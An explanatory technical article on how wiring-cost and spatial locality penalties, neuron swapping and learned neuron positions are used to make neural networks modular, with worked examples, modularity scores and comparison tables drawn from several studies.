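# Wiring-cost and spatial locality penalties for making neural networks modular

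## Why ordinary networks have no spatial structure, and what a module is

An artificial neural network is a program that transforms numbers by passing them through many simple computing elements, called neurons, linked by connections of adjustable strength. In a brain, every neuron has a physical position, and a connection between two distant neurons takes more tissue, energy and time. Artificial neurons ordinarily have no position. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have assigned each neuron coordinates on a line, on a sheet or in a volume, then added a penalty during training, either on long connections or on neighbouring neurons that behave differently. They hope this will make the network form modules, which are groups of neurons that each do a recognisable part of the work. It is still unclear whether the groups that form do distinct jobs, and whether the penalties work in networks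 much larger than the small ones used in most of the experiments.

### Neurons, weights and penalties

In the simplest design, the feedforward network, neurons form layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant called its bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. It passes the result, called its activation, to the following layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A large weight, positive or negative, gives one neuron a strong influence on another, and a weight of zero is equivalent to no connection.

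Training is the search for good weights. The task loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers on a set of examples. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Designers often add a second term to the task loss. The most common one here is the L1 penalty, which makes the whole quantity

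total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all weights),

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Every weight now costs something in proportion to its size, so training pushes weights that contribute little towards zero and leaves a sparse network. Distance does not enter the sum. A weight of 0.5 costs the same wherever its two ends lie.

### Why no layout is better than another

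If two neurons in the same hidden layer swap places and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same for every input. Each neuron in the next layer still adds up the same weighted activations, only in a different order. The task loss therefore doesn't change, and neither does the L1 penalty, because the weights have the same values as before.

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change what a neural network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023), which introduced brain-inspired modular training (a method that penalises longer connections more), conjectures that this symmetry explains why artificial networks lack the modularity of brains. A layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, all equally good by every quantity that ordinary training uses.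 Random initialisation does not favour any ordering either, because the initial weights of all the neurons in a layer are normally drawn from the same distribution. A trained network is therefore as likely to end up in one order as in any other.

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Each layer sits on its own line, one step above the previous layer, with its two neurons at positions 0 and 1. Four connections have weight 1 and form two chains. The first input feeds hidden neuron A, which feeds the first output, and the second input feeds hidden neuron B, which feeds the second output. All other connections have weight 0. The length of a connection is its city-block distance, which is the number of sideways steps plus the number of upward steps.

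With A at position 0 and B at position 1, each of the four connections runs straight up and has length 1, for a total of 4. Swapping A and B makes each connection go one step up and one step across, so each has length 2 and the total is 8. The network still computes the same function, and the L1 penalty is 4 in both layouts. The wiring cost is the sum over connections of absolute weight times length, which equals the total length here because all four weights are 1. Only a penalty that depends on length, as this one does, distinguishes the two layouts.

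### Three senses of "module"

Writers on the subject use "modular" for at least three properties, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Structural modularity concerns the wiring alone: dense connections within groups of neurons, sparse ones between them. The usual score is Newman's Q. For a network with m connections and a given division into groups,

Q = sum over groups of [ e/m − (d/2m)² ].

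Here e is the number of connections with both ends inside the group, and d is the sum of the connection counts of the group's neurons. The first term is the share of all connections that fall inside the group. The second is the share we would expect there if we rewired the network at random but kept each neuron's number of connections the same.

In a network of two three-neuron triangles joined by one bridging connection, 3 of the 7 connections lie inside each triangle, and d is 7 for each. Q is then 6/7 − 2 × (7/14)², or about 0.36. If the two neurons joined by the bridge swap groups, only 2 of the 7 connections stay inside a group, and Q falls to about −0.21. With the original groups and no bridge, Q is 0.5. For k equal groups with no connections between them, Q is 1 − 1/k, so the perfectly separate five-group case in *Bottlenecks, Modularity, and the Neural Control of Behavior* scores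 0.8.

Researchers report a network's Q as the highest value over all possible divisions into modules. Finding that maximum exactly is impractical for all but trivial networks, so they use approximate search, which can return different groups on different runs. Many also multiply the expected share by an adjustable factor that favours larger or smaller modules. *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* (Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues, 2018) points out that there is no definitive rule for setting this factor.

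A more serious problem, which affects any method that shortens wires, is that a network can score high on Q merely because its connections are local. Betzel and colleagues built six artificial networks of equal density, three with real modules and three without. The network with eight modules scored highest, but a regular lattice and a network that linked nodes by distance alone came next, ahead of the networks with two and four modules. The same effect appears in a row of six neurons, each joined only to its neighbours. The row has no groups in any ordinary sense, yet cutting it in half gives a Q of 0.3, not far below the two bridged triangles. A rise in Q after training with a length penalty is therefore weak evidence that distinct modules have formed.

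Neurons belong to the same functional module if they take part in the same computations or tasks, whatever their wiring. Anatomical modularity also requires the neurons in each functional module to lie close together in space. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *Growing Brains* for recurrent networks, in which hidden neurons feed their activations back to one another from one time step to the next. When trained on tasks that share subtasks, these networks can develop clusters of neurons with similar activity. But when the researchers trained one with an L1 penalty and laid its hidden neurons out on a grid, the clusters were no better grouped in space than after a random shuffle, as expected from the permutation symmetry. The researchers also warn that purely functional clusters can be short-lived, since a cluster that depends on correlations in the input may vanish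 when those correlations change.

The crossed layout above shows the same separation between structure and anatomy. Its two chains share no connections, so its Q is 0.5, and each chain has its own input and output. Swapping A and B changes none of this and only places each hidden neuron next to the other chain.

A network can also have modular wiring without dividing the work between its modules. *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* trained recurrent networks with modular wiring on a categorisation task. When the limits on which neurons could send or receive signals between modules were too tight, training could produce networks that solved the whole task inside one module. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* makes the general point that defining modules by their structure does not necessarily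 show what they do. Finding out requires looking at their activity, or silencing a group of neurons and seeing which abilities suffer.

### What modules would be good for

Suppose a network has two abilities and no weight serves both. An engineer could then study the neurons behind one ability without understanding the others, test them alone, or remove that ability by setting their weights to zero, leaving the other ability unaffected. None of this is possible if every weight serves both abilities. Liu and colleagues, in *Seeing is Believing*, want modules for the first of these uses, because working out how a network computes its answers may be much easier once it is divided into smaller pieces.

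*Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks* (Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi, 2000) gives an older argument for modularity, based on learning. When one weight affects two tasks, training may push it up for one task and down for the other. This conflict cannot arise if each weight belongs to only one task. The paper's test case is the What and Where task, which Rueckl and colleagues devised in 1989. A network sees one of nine shapes in one of nine places on a 5-by-5 grid and must report both the shape and the place. Rueckl and colleagues found that the best design gave 14 of the 18 hidden neurons to shape, the harder task, and 4 to place. It learned much better than a network whose hidden neurons all served both tasks.

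Training generally does not produce modules unaided, even when they would work better. Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, notes that standard gradient descent tends to spread the processing over the whole hidden layer. Whether modules work better also depends on the error measure. In his simulations of evolving networks on the What and Where task, modular designs performed best when training minimised the squared error. When he switched to cross-entropy, another common error measure, even better networks evolved, and those were not modular. *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* also reports simulations in which the evolved networks stayed non-modular, and changing the network size and mutation rates made no difference. If efficiency alone does not produce modules, a physical constraint might.

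### From short wires in brains to short wires in models

Researchers borrowed a constraint called wiring economy, the idea that nervous systems keep the total length of their connections low. Connections take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) cites several studies, including work by Chklovskii and colleagues on cortical circuits, which suggest that evolution has minimised the total length of the brain's wiring, either by removing long connections or by placing neurons so that their connections are short. The idea that modules might be a side effect of this saving goes back to Ramón y Cajal at the end of the nineteenth century. Betzel and colleagues stress that brains still keep a small number of long connections, presumably because these carry information quickly between distant regions.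 A penalty added to a task loss works in the same way, since a long connection survives if it lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty.

Jacobs and Jordan (1992) brought the idea to artificial networks in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*. They started from evidence that newborns' brains may be less clearly modular than adults', and asked whether a bias toward short-range connections could produce modules during learning. In their simulations, systems with this bias tended to split tasks into subtasks, and recurrent subsystems became more independent of one another. Individual neurons developed local receptive fields, each drawing its input from a limited neighbourhood. The systems also developed features typical of topographic maps, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring inputs. These results include precursors of both families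 of penalty in use today, those on long wires and those on dissimilar neighbours.

Di Ferdinando and colleagues objected that Jacobs and Jordan had positioned the neurons by hand in a way that tended to produce separate What and Where modules, so the layout partly determined the result. Clune and colleagues add that an attempt to repeat the result with other learning algorithms had failed. Bullinaria describes later simulations in which connections grew along simulated chemical gradients. No modules appeared until the modellers limited connection length and moved the outputs for the two tasks far enough apart. This supports both the claim that a bias toward short connections encourages modules and the objection that the result depends on where the neurons are placed.

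Clune and colleagues used simulated evolution instead of gradient descent. Their networks received input from a "retina" of eight pixels and had to detect whether an object, meaning one of a set of target patterns, was present on both the left half and the right half. The task thus splits into a left problem, a right problem and a final "and". The networks were tiny, with hidden layers of at most 8, 4 and 2 neurons and weights restricted to −2, −1, 1 and 2. In each trial, a population of 1,000 evolved for 25,000 generations by random mutation and selection. The researchers ran 50 trials with selection based on performance alone, and 50 in which selection also took connection cost into account a quarter of the time. The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with hidden neurons placed to minimize that sum.

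| Median or share of trials | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Newman's Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| One neuron solves the left problem, another the right | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |

The last row comes from a follow-up in which networks that had mastered the first task had to determine whether an object appeared on either side. This second task reuses the two subproblems and changes only how they combine. For networks switched from the second task to the first, the medians were 222.5 generations without the cost and 12 with it.

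The researchers also mapped the best performance they could find for each combination of wiring cost and modularity. Perfect networks appeared throughout the map, both modular and non-modular, so selection for performance alone did not favor modules. Among the perfect networks with the lowest wiring costs, however, lower cost went with higher modularity. As with the permutation symmetry, many solutions are equally good and a cost breaks the tie, but here the solutions are different wirings rather than different layouts of one wiring.

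Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) later found, in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, that a connection cost also leads networks to arrange their modules hierarchically. Without the cost, this did not happen even on hierarchical tasks. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, simulated animals that evolved under a connection cost learned associations faster in their first summer and winter and performed better in later years.

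In one control experiment, Clune and colleagues gave the networks a task that does not divide, reporting whether any four pixels were on. The connection cost still raised Q, though less than on the divisible task, so high structural modularity can arise even when there are no separate jobs to do. In a second control, they shuffled the positions of the inputs so that the pixels of one half no longer sat together, and Q was 0.35, not significantly different from the result with orderly inputs. In a third, they penalised the number of connections instead of their length, and the results were much the same. In these small networks, having fewer connections may therefore account for most of the effect, and geometry for rather little. Penalising the number of connections is closely related to the L1 penalty, so showing that distance itself matters requires a length penalty to beat L1, not just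 an unpenalised network.

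## Charging each connection for its length

In brain-inspired modular training, Liu and colleagues give every neuron a position, add a penalty for connection length to the task loss, and train with ordinary gradient descent. They also occasionally swap neurons within a layer to shorten connections.

### The loss

The layers lie one above another, a distance y* apart, and every layer has the same width A. In a layer of n neurons, neuron j sits at

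x = A × j / n.

Each connection runs from one layer to the next, so its length is the sideways distance between its two ends plus the gap between the layers:

length = |x₁ − x₂| + y*.

The whole quantity that training minimises is

total loss = task loss + λ × [ sum over connections of (length × |weight|) + sum over biases of (y* × |bias|) ].

A bias belongs to one neuron, so it has no sideways distance and receives the same length penalty as a connection that runs straight up.

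The strength λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes wiring relative to task errors, and the width A sets how much that penalty depends on distance. With A = 0, all the neurons in a layer sit at the same point and every connection has length y*. The bracket then becomes y* times the sum of all absolute weights and biases, which is the L1 penalty again. Doubling both A and y* while halving λ leaves the loss unchanged, so only the ratio of A to y* determines how strongly the penalty prefers short connections.

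### What the penalty does to one weight

For a weight w on a connection of length d, the penalty adds λd to the gradient of the loss when w is positive and −λd when w is negative. If the gradient of the task loss with respect to w is zero, each step of gradient descent moves w towards zero by the learning rate times λd. The size of this step does not depend on the size of the weight, but it doubles if the connection is twice as long.

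The penalty rises with slope λd on either side of zero. Moving away from zero lowers the total loss only if the task loss falls more steeply than the penalty rises, so the weight stays at zero unless the size of g exceeds λd.

For their formula-fitting tasks, Liu and colleagues set A = 2 and y* = 0.1. Lengths then range from 0.1, for a connection straight up, to 2.1, for one that crosses the full width. The longest real connections are slightly shorter than 2.1 because the formula for x leaves a small gap at one end of each layer. A connection of length 2.1 needs 21 times the task gradient that one of length 0.1 needs for its weight to leave zero. The table uses λ = 0.01, the highest value in those tasks. Its third column assumes a task loss of ½(w − 0.02)², for which the best weight without a penalty is 0.02, and its last column assumes plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001.

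| Length of connection | Task gradient needed to leave zero | Final weight if the task alone favours 0.02 | Steps to remove an unneeded weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (straight up) | 0.001 | 0.019 | 100,000 |
| 1.1 (half the width across) | 0.011 | 0.009 | about 9,100 |
| 2.1 (full width across) | 0.021 | 0 | about 4,800 |

The last column needs a correction for the real experiments because Liu and colleagues trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. When only the penalty acts on a weight, this division cancels the factor λd, so long and short connections shrink at about the same speed. The thresholds in the second column still hold, because Adam rescales the sum of the two slopes without changing the balance between them. In practice, weights also do not land exactly on zero, since each finite step tends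 to overshoot it. Liu and colleagues draw every weight in their network diagrams and note that the diagrams look sparse only because the eye cannot see very thin lines.

The two versions of the paper calculate sideways distance differently. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues spread the neurons over a width of A and then multiply the sideways distance by A again. Taken literally, this gives a longest connection of 4.1 and a ratio of 41. The journal version applies A once, and the figures of 2.1 and 21 follow that version. The ratio also varies between experiments. For modular addition and the small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), the layers were 0.5 apart and A was still 2, so lengths ran from 0.5 to 2.5 and the longest connection needed only five times the gradient of the shortest.

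### Raising the price, then lowering it

In the formula-fitting tasks, λ was 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. The modular addition task followed the same pattern with λ a hundred times larger. Liu and colleagues do not explain the schedule, but the arithmetic for a single weight suggests a reason for each phase.

Starting with a small λ lets the network find a solution before the penalty removes connections it might need. Raising λ then drives to zero every weight whose task gradient is below the raised threshold. It also shrinks the surviving weights below the values that minimize the task loss. In the table, the weight on the connection of length 1.1 ends at 0.009 instead of 0.02. Reducing λ to 0.001 lets it recover to about 0.019.

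Lowering the penalty could also let removed connections grow back. In the one-weight example, the longest connection would grow back, because its threshold drops to 0.0021 while the task gradient is still 0.02. In a real network, two things can preserve the pruning from the middle phase after the penalty drops. First, other connections may have taken over the removed connection's work, leaving it with little task gradient. Second, a neuron that has lost its bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights cannot recover, however low the penalty. The task gradient on an incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weights, which are zero. The gradient on an outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's activation, which is also zero under SiLU, the activation function in these experiments.

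The method does not require the final reduction in λ. For the transformer and for a network that classified handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues only raised λ, from 0.001 to 0.01, 0.1 and then 0.3, and stopped training at the highest value.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) replaces each absolute weight in the penalty with log(|w| + 1) before multiplying by distance. At equal distance, L1 penalizes two weights of 1 as much as one weight of 2. With the logarithm, the two weights contribute 1.39 and the single weight 1.10, so the penalty favors concentrating the same total weight in one connection. The slope of this penalty is λd/(1 + |w|), so the threshold for a weight at zero is the same as before, but large weights are pushed less strongly toward zero.

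### Which distance, and in how many dimensions

The formula for length uses city-block distance. Liu and colleagues also give a straight-line version, the square root of the sum of the squared sideways and upward distances. The two lengths are nearly equal for the longest connections (2.1 and 2.0) but differ more for near neighbours. With layers 0.1 apart, a sideways shift of 0.05 raises the city-block length by 50% and the straight-line length by only 12%. City-block distance therefore favours connections that run exactly straight up more strongly. In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues prefer it because it is more consistent with the L1 penalty, which also adds up absolute values.

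Neurons can be placed in any space with a defined distance, and the choice of space determines how many can be close to one another. A neuron has 6 others within three steps on a line and 24 on a square grid. For images, Liu and colleagues arranged each layer as a flat sheet and stacked the sheets in three dimensions, so that neighbouring pixels stayed neighbours. On a line, vertically adjacent pixels would have been a whole row apart.

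The recurrent networks in *Growing Brains* have 400 hidden neurons on a 20-by-20 grid with sides of length 1. Every weight has the plain L1 penalty, and connections between hidden neurons have an extra penalty of A times their distance. With A = 1, the longest of these connections is penalized 2.9 times as heavily as a neuron's connection to itself, compared with the factor of 21 above. The printed distance formula divides by 400, but the grid spacing requires 20. Dividing by 400 would make the longest distance less than 0.1 and the penalty almost indistinguishable from L1. The paper plots connections at distances of around 0.6, so the 400 is probably a misprint. Because of this discrepancy and the doubled A in the preprint, a value of A means little without the coordinates used with it.

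### Cheaper wiring that is no shorter

The wiring cost multiplies each connection's length by its weight, so training can lower the cost by shifting weight between connections without shortening any of them. This is easiest to see with ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c scales its activation by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels this change, so the network still computes the same function.

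Suppose such a neuron has no bias, one incoming weight of 1 over a length of 2.1, and one outgoing weight of 1 over a length of 0.1. The cost is 2.2. With c = 0.22, the incoming weight falls to 0.22, the outgoing weight rises to about 4.6, and the cost drops to 0.92. The long connection remains, so the signal still crosses the full width of the layer.

This also changes which layouts have the lowest penalty. Splitting the same sideways trip evenly between two connections of length 1.1 again gives a total length of 2.2, but no rescaling can bring the penalty below 2.2. A long jump followed by a short step therefore has less than half the penalty of two medium steps. For a chain of two connections, the minimum penalty is twice the square root of (first length × second length × product of the two weights), which is lowest when one of the lengths is very small. The rescaling is only approximate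 for SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so the effect should be weaker but still present in the networks of Liu and colleagues.

A fall in wiring cost during training is therefore poor evidence that connections have become shorter. A safer measure is the total length of the remaining connections, regardless of their weights. *Growing Brains* calculates this total for connections with a weight above 0.01, so moderate rescaling changes it only where a weight crosses that cutoff.

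### Sparsity and locality arrive together

A length penalty pushes a network toward both shorter and fewer connections, and raising A strengthens both effects. Two neurons at random positions in layers of width 2 are on average 0.67 apart sideways, so with y* = 0.1 the average connection has a length of 0.77, compared with 0.1 when A = 0. Setting A to zero without changing λ therefore removes the effect of distance but also cuts the average penalty on a weight almost eightfold. If the network with the length penalty then turns out sparser or more modular, the cause might be distance or simply a heavier penalty.

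In the preprint, Liu and colleagues trained networks on a small regression problem with several penalties, then set the smallest parameters to zero and tracked the test loss. The length penalty gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of remaining parameters than L1 did. That advantage may have little to do with geometry unless the two penalties had comparable average strengths.

A fairer method compares whole curves of accuracy against sparsity, as Liu and colleagues do in *Growing Brains*. The length penalty had a better curve than L1 when the hidden neurons were on a two-dimensional grid, but the curves were similar when the neurons were on a line. Any gain in efficiency seems to depend on the layout. But neurons with similar functions grouped together spatially in both layouts under the length penalty, and in neither under L1.

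Other methods produce some form of modularity without using distance. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trained a network on several rules and extracted the weights that mattered for each. Without a penalty, these sets were large and diffuse, and each only partly preserved its rule. With a plain L1 penalty, each set performed its rule substantially better, though the share of weights in the sets hardly changed. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) starts from random noise that grows with a neuron's activation. In a simple linear network with only one input active at a time, this noise acts on average as a penalty on the products of incoming and outgoing weights. This penalty encourages each hidden neuron to draw on few inputs, and the network's connections divide into groups.

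Scaling the penalty by distance does seem to raise the modularity score when the penalty is strong. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), which trains the positions of neurons as well as their weights, compared penalties of increasing strength. The score kept rising when the penalty was scaled by distance, but seemed to peak at a weaker penalty without that scaling. Since local wiring can raise such scores without any distinct groups, this is better evidence that distance changes the wiring than that it produces modules with separate jobs.

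### Neighbours with nothing in common

The penalty contains weights and positions but no activations, so it cannot reward neurons for doing similar work. It pulls two neurons together only if a connection joins them or both connect to the same third neuron. It does not push unrelated neurons apart. If two chains of neurons run straight up through the layers and share no connections, the wiring cost is the same whether they are side by side or at opposite ends of the network. A map of a trained network could therefore show one tight cluster that contains two unrelated computations. Even a strong, short connection shows only that one neuron affects the other, perhaps by suppressing it.

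*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) reports that combining the length penalty with swaps gave better and sparser circuits in less time for a small digit classifier. A circuit here is a set of neurons that contributes to a particular subtask, such as detecting closed loops in handwritten digits. The search for circuits uses activation patching, which copies activations from one input's run into another's to see which neurons change the output. Because this search ignores position, spatial modules might not match circuits, and forcing neurons into spatial groups might even make circuits harder to find. Nainani lists this possibility as a hypothesis, but the classifier results went the other way.

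## Deciding where each neuron sits

A length penalty requires each neuron to have a position, and the initial positions are arbitrary. The seventh neuron in a hidden layer gets the seventh position, regardless of what it later computes. Gradient descent changes the weights but not the neurons' positions, so a trained network can keep long connections that a different arrangement would have made short.

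### Why gradient descent leaves crossed wires

The two crossed chains described earlier have a wiring cost of 8, against 4 when uncrossed. To uncross them by changing weights alone, training would have to shrink the weights of the four long connections from 1 to 0 and grow those of four short ones from 0 to 1. Suppose all eight weights change at the same pace, and the hidden neurons pass on their sums unchanged. Halfway through, every weight is 0.5 and the wiring cost has fallen to 6, but each output is now the average of the two inputs. If the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error of each output has risen from 0 to 0.5, while the penalty, with λ at 0.01, has fallen by only 0.02.

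A spare neuron in a better position does not help much. Say it sits directly above the first input and directly below the first output, and its incoming and outgoing weights have both reached 0.1. It contributes their product, 0.01, to the output, so the working chain's contribution can fall by only that much. This takes about 0.005 off each of the chain's weights and lowers the wiring cost by 0.02, while the new connections add 0.2. Moving the whole computation to the spare neuron would lower the total loss, but the first steps raise it, so gradient descent does not take them. In practice, Liu and colleagues also found that their networks could settle in poor local minima that still contained long connections.

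### The swap algorithm

Their remedy is to stop every S training steps and rearrange the neurons directly. In each layer, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Give each neuron an importance score, the sum of the absolute values of all its incoming and outgoing weights.
2. Select the k neurons with the highest scores.
3. For each of these, calculate how the wiring cost would change if it swapped places with each other neuron in the layer.
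4. Make the swap that lowers the wiring cost most, or none if no swap lowers it.

Swapping two neurons' positions doesn't change the network's output, because each neuron keeps its weights and bias. On the crossed chains, one swap undoes the crossing without passing through any of the bad intermediate states.

In the experiments, S was 200, which gives about 100 rounds of swapping in a run of 20,000 steps. The formula-fitting tasks used k = 6, and the larger tasks used k = 30. Liu and colleagues give the complexity of a round as O(nkL), for L layers of n neurons each. With 100 neurons in a layer and k = 30, that is about 3,000 candidate swaps per layer. The formula seems to include only the number of candidates, and not the work of evaluating each one, which requires adding up the connections of two neurons and takes longer in a wider layer.

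Input and output neurons can also swap places, unless their order matters. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the input pixels stayed in place but the ten outputs could move. The outputs for 1 and 7 ended up side by side, probably because the two digits look alike.

Transformers allow fewer swaps. Their attention layers have several heads that work independently, so a neuron can swap places only with others in its own head, although two whole heads in the same layer can also swap. Most layers also read from and add to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. Any reordering of that list applies to every layer at once, so a swap that shortens connections in one layer may lengthen them in another.

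### What each ingredient adds

Liu and colleagues compared five ways of training a network with two hidden layers on a toy regression problem. The network had to calculate x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ from four inputs. The task divides naturally because both outputs need the same two products.

| Training method | Resulting network |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Dense, with a lower test loss than the full method |
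| L1 | Fairly sparse but not modular |
| L1 with locality (the length penalty) | Reasonably easy to read, but some long connections remain |
| L1 with swaps | Reasonably easy to read |
| L1 with locality and swaps | Simplest, with two clearly parallel modules and a lower test loss than L1 alone |

These are judgements by eye on one small problem, and Liu and colleagues claim only that the last network is the most interpretable "at least visually". Adding swaps to the length penalty made no clear difference in the pruning test mentioned earlier, which is more objective.

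Swaps should do little without the length penalty. A swap changes neither the task loss nor the L1 penalty, so training should continue exactly as it would have without the swap, provided that the optimiser's running averages move with the neurons. L1 with swaps should therefore produce the same network as L1 alone, with connected neurons placed closer together, and the same Newman's Q, which ignores position. Swaps can affect what the network learns only when the penalty depends on length, because moving a neuron then changes the penalty on its connections. Liu and colleagues published modularity scores for no penalty, L1 and the full method, so we cannot use them to separate the effect of swaps from that of the length penalty.

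*KAN 2.0* (2024) reused the swap method, under the name auto_swap, to look for modules in trained ordinary networks and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Swapping can bring the neurons of an existing module together, but it cannot create a module that training did not produce. In one task, each of five outputs depended on its own pair of input bits, and swapping revealed the modules in both kinds of network. In the other, the output was the majority vote of three majority votes. The KAN's structure was visible even before swapping, but the ordinary network's overall structure was unclear both before and after.

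### Why the best layout is hard to find

A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings, too many to check one by one, but the best one can be found efficiently if the layers above and below stay fixed. The wiring cost of putting a neuron in a given slot then does not depend on where the rest of its layer sits, so matching neurons to slots is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs from a table of costs. Standard algorithms solve it exactly in a time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons.

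The problem is harder when neighbouring layers can move as well. The length of a connection then depends on where both of its neurons sit, so the wiring cost of putting a neuron in a given slot changes whenever a neuron it connects to moves. This is a form of the quadratic assignment problem, and no known algorithm solves all large cases of it exactly in a reasonable time. In recurrent networks, the same problem arises within a single layer, because the hidden neurons connect to one another.

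Swapping one pair at a time can therefore stop too early. Suppose two chains run through two hidden layers, with the inputs and outputs fixed, and both hidden layers are in the wrong order. Each chain steps sideways going into the first hidden layer and back again coming out of the second, for a total wiring cost of 10. Swapping the neurons in either layer alone only moves one of the sideways steps to the middle, so the cost stays at 10. Swapping both would lower it to 6, but the algorithm makes neither swap because neither reduces the cost by itself. In the journal version of their paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that swapping layer by layer cannot resolve such global problems. Even within one layer, the algorithm can miss an improvement that requires three neurons to change places together.

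### Letting the neurons move

Gradient descent could adjust the neurons' coordinates, but not with wiring cost as the only guide, because that cost is lowest when every neuron is in the same place. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* predicts this collapse if distance is only a cost, and points out that the benefits of modular structure would then vanish, since every connection pattern would have the same wiring cost. Fixed slots prevent the collapse because two neurons can never share one, but a method that learns coordinates has to make distance useful for the task.

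*Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions* (Erb, Boccato and colleagues, 2025) sets the weight between two neurons to 1 divided by the distance between them, with a learned sign for each neuron that makes its output count as positive or negative. Each layer is a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, on which its neurons can slide. Training adjusts the biases, the signs, two coordinates per neuron and the two gaps between layers, but no individual weights. A network with 2,048 hidden neurons needs only 10,576 trainable numbers this way, compared with 1,628,170 for an ordinary one.

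| Network for classifying handwritten digits | Trainable numbers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned positions, 2,048 hidden neurons | 10,576 | 92.2% |
| Ordinary, 14 hidden neurons | 11,140 | 94.3% |
| Learned positions, neurons free to leave their sheets | 13,416 | 93.4% |
| Ordinary, 17 hidden neurons | 13,525 | 95.1% |
| Ordinary, 2,048 hidden neurons | 1,628,170 | 97.5% |

So a tiny ordinary network makes better use of the same number of parameters. The opposite was true for spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. They scored 92.2% with learned positions, against 90.3% for the ordinary network with 14 hidden neurons. Using up to 32 dimensions improved the non-spiking networks with learned positions, but they still scored below ordinary networks with a similar number of parameters.

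The rule ties a neuron's weights together, because moving the neuron changes all of them at once. No distance is infinite, so no weight can be zero, and every neuron receives some input from the whole previous layer. Erb and colleagues suggest that this explains why their networks tolerate pruning well. With 95% of the connections removed after training, the network with learned positions outperformed even the large ordinary network. However, the rule has no effect on the wiring cost defined earlier, because weight times length is exactly 1 for every connection and the sum is the same in every layout.

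### Distance as delay

In *Space as Time*, the distance between two neurons determines how long a signal takes to travel between them. The networks are spiking and recurrent, with 128 hidden neurons on a plane, and they classify recordings of spoken digits encoded as pulses in 700 frequency channels. For each connection, training computes whether an earlier or later arrival would lower the task loss. Each neuron is pulled towards or pushed away from the neurons it connects to accordingly, and it moves by the combined effect. The positions take 256 numbers, compared with 16,384 for a separate delay between every pair of neurons, and the two approaches reached similar accuracy.

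The researchers then added a distance cost, but applied it only to the weights and trained the positions on the task loss alone. They divided every distance by the current average distance, which keeps the penalty's overall strength comparable to that of plain L1. This avoids much of the unfairness that arises when a length penalty is also heavier overall. The steady rise in modularity mentioned earlier for the distance cost is an average over 20 random seeds of these networks.

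The comparison with plain L1 is weakest at the strongest setting, where the networks without the distance cost had stopped using their recurrent connections. The researchers could remove all of these connections without losing accuracy, so their low modularity score is not very informative. Accuracy also fell as either penalty grew. Channels of similar frequency came to feed neighbouring hidden neurons, but *Space as Time* describes the precise roles of the clusters as unclear and suggests testing on tasks with several parts.

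### Distance as the rule for connecting

Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, use distance to decide which connections exist. Their method, Learned Wiring or LeWi, gives each neuron a trainable position in an abstract three-dimensional space, called its embedding. Two neurons in adjacent layers connect only if they lie within a fixed radius R of each other. The effective weight is

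learned weight × gate × mask,

where the gate is a smooth function that falls with distance, and the mask is 1 inside the radius and 0 outside it. Training adjusts positions and weights together on the task loss, with no wiring cost. If strengthening a connection would lower the loss, its two ends move closer, and if weakening it would, they move apart. This repulsion is what the wiring cost lacks.

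For the main tests, Zhou and colleagues built functions from smaller ones so that they knew the correct structure. Most of these functions had eight inputs, and the networks had four hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The table gives the average error over training sets of 512 to 32,768 examples, on a scale where always guessing the mean scores 1.

| Method | Tree of two-input functions | Two-input functions with shared results | Four separate pairs | One eight-input function |
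|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.633 | 0.271 | 0.018 | 0.066 |
| L1 | 0.626 | 0.268 | 0.013 | 0.066 |
| Brain-inspired modular training | 0.592 | 0.211 | 0.013 | 0.066 |
| Weights from positions (Erb and colleagues) | 0.861 | 0.643 | 0.233 | 0.404 |
| LeWi | 0.508 | 0.179 | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Correct wiring supplied in advance | 0.388 | 0.044 | 0.003 | – |

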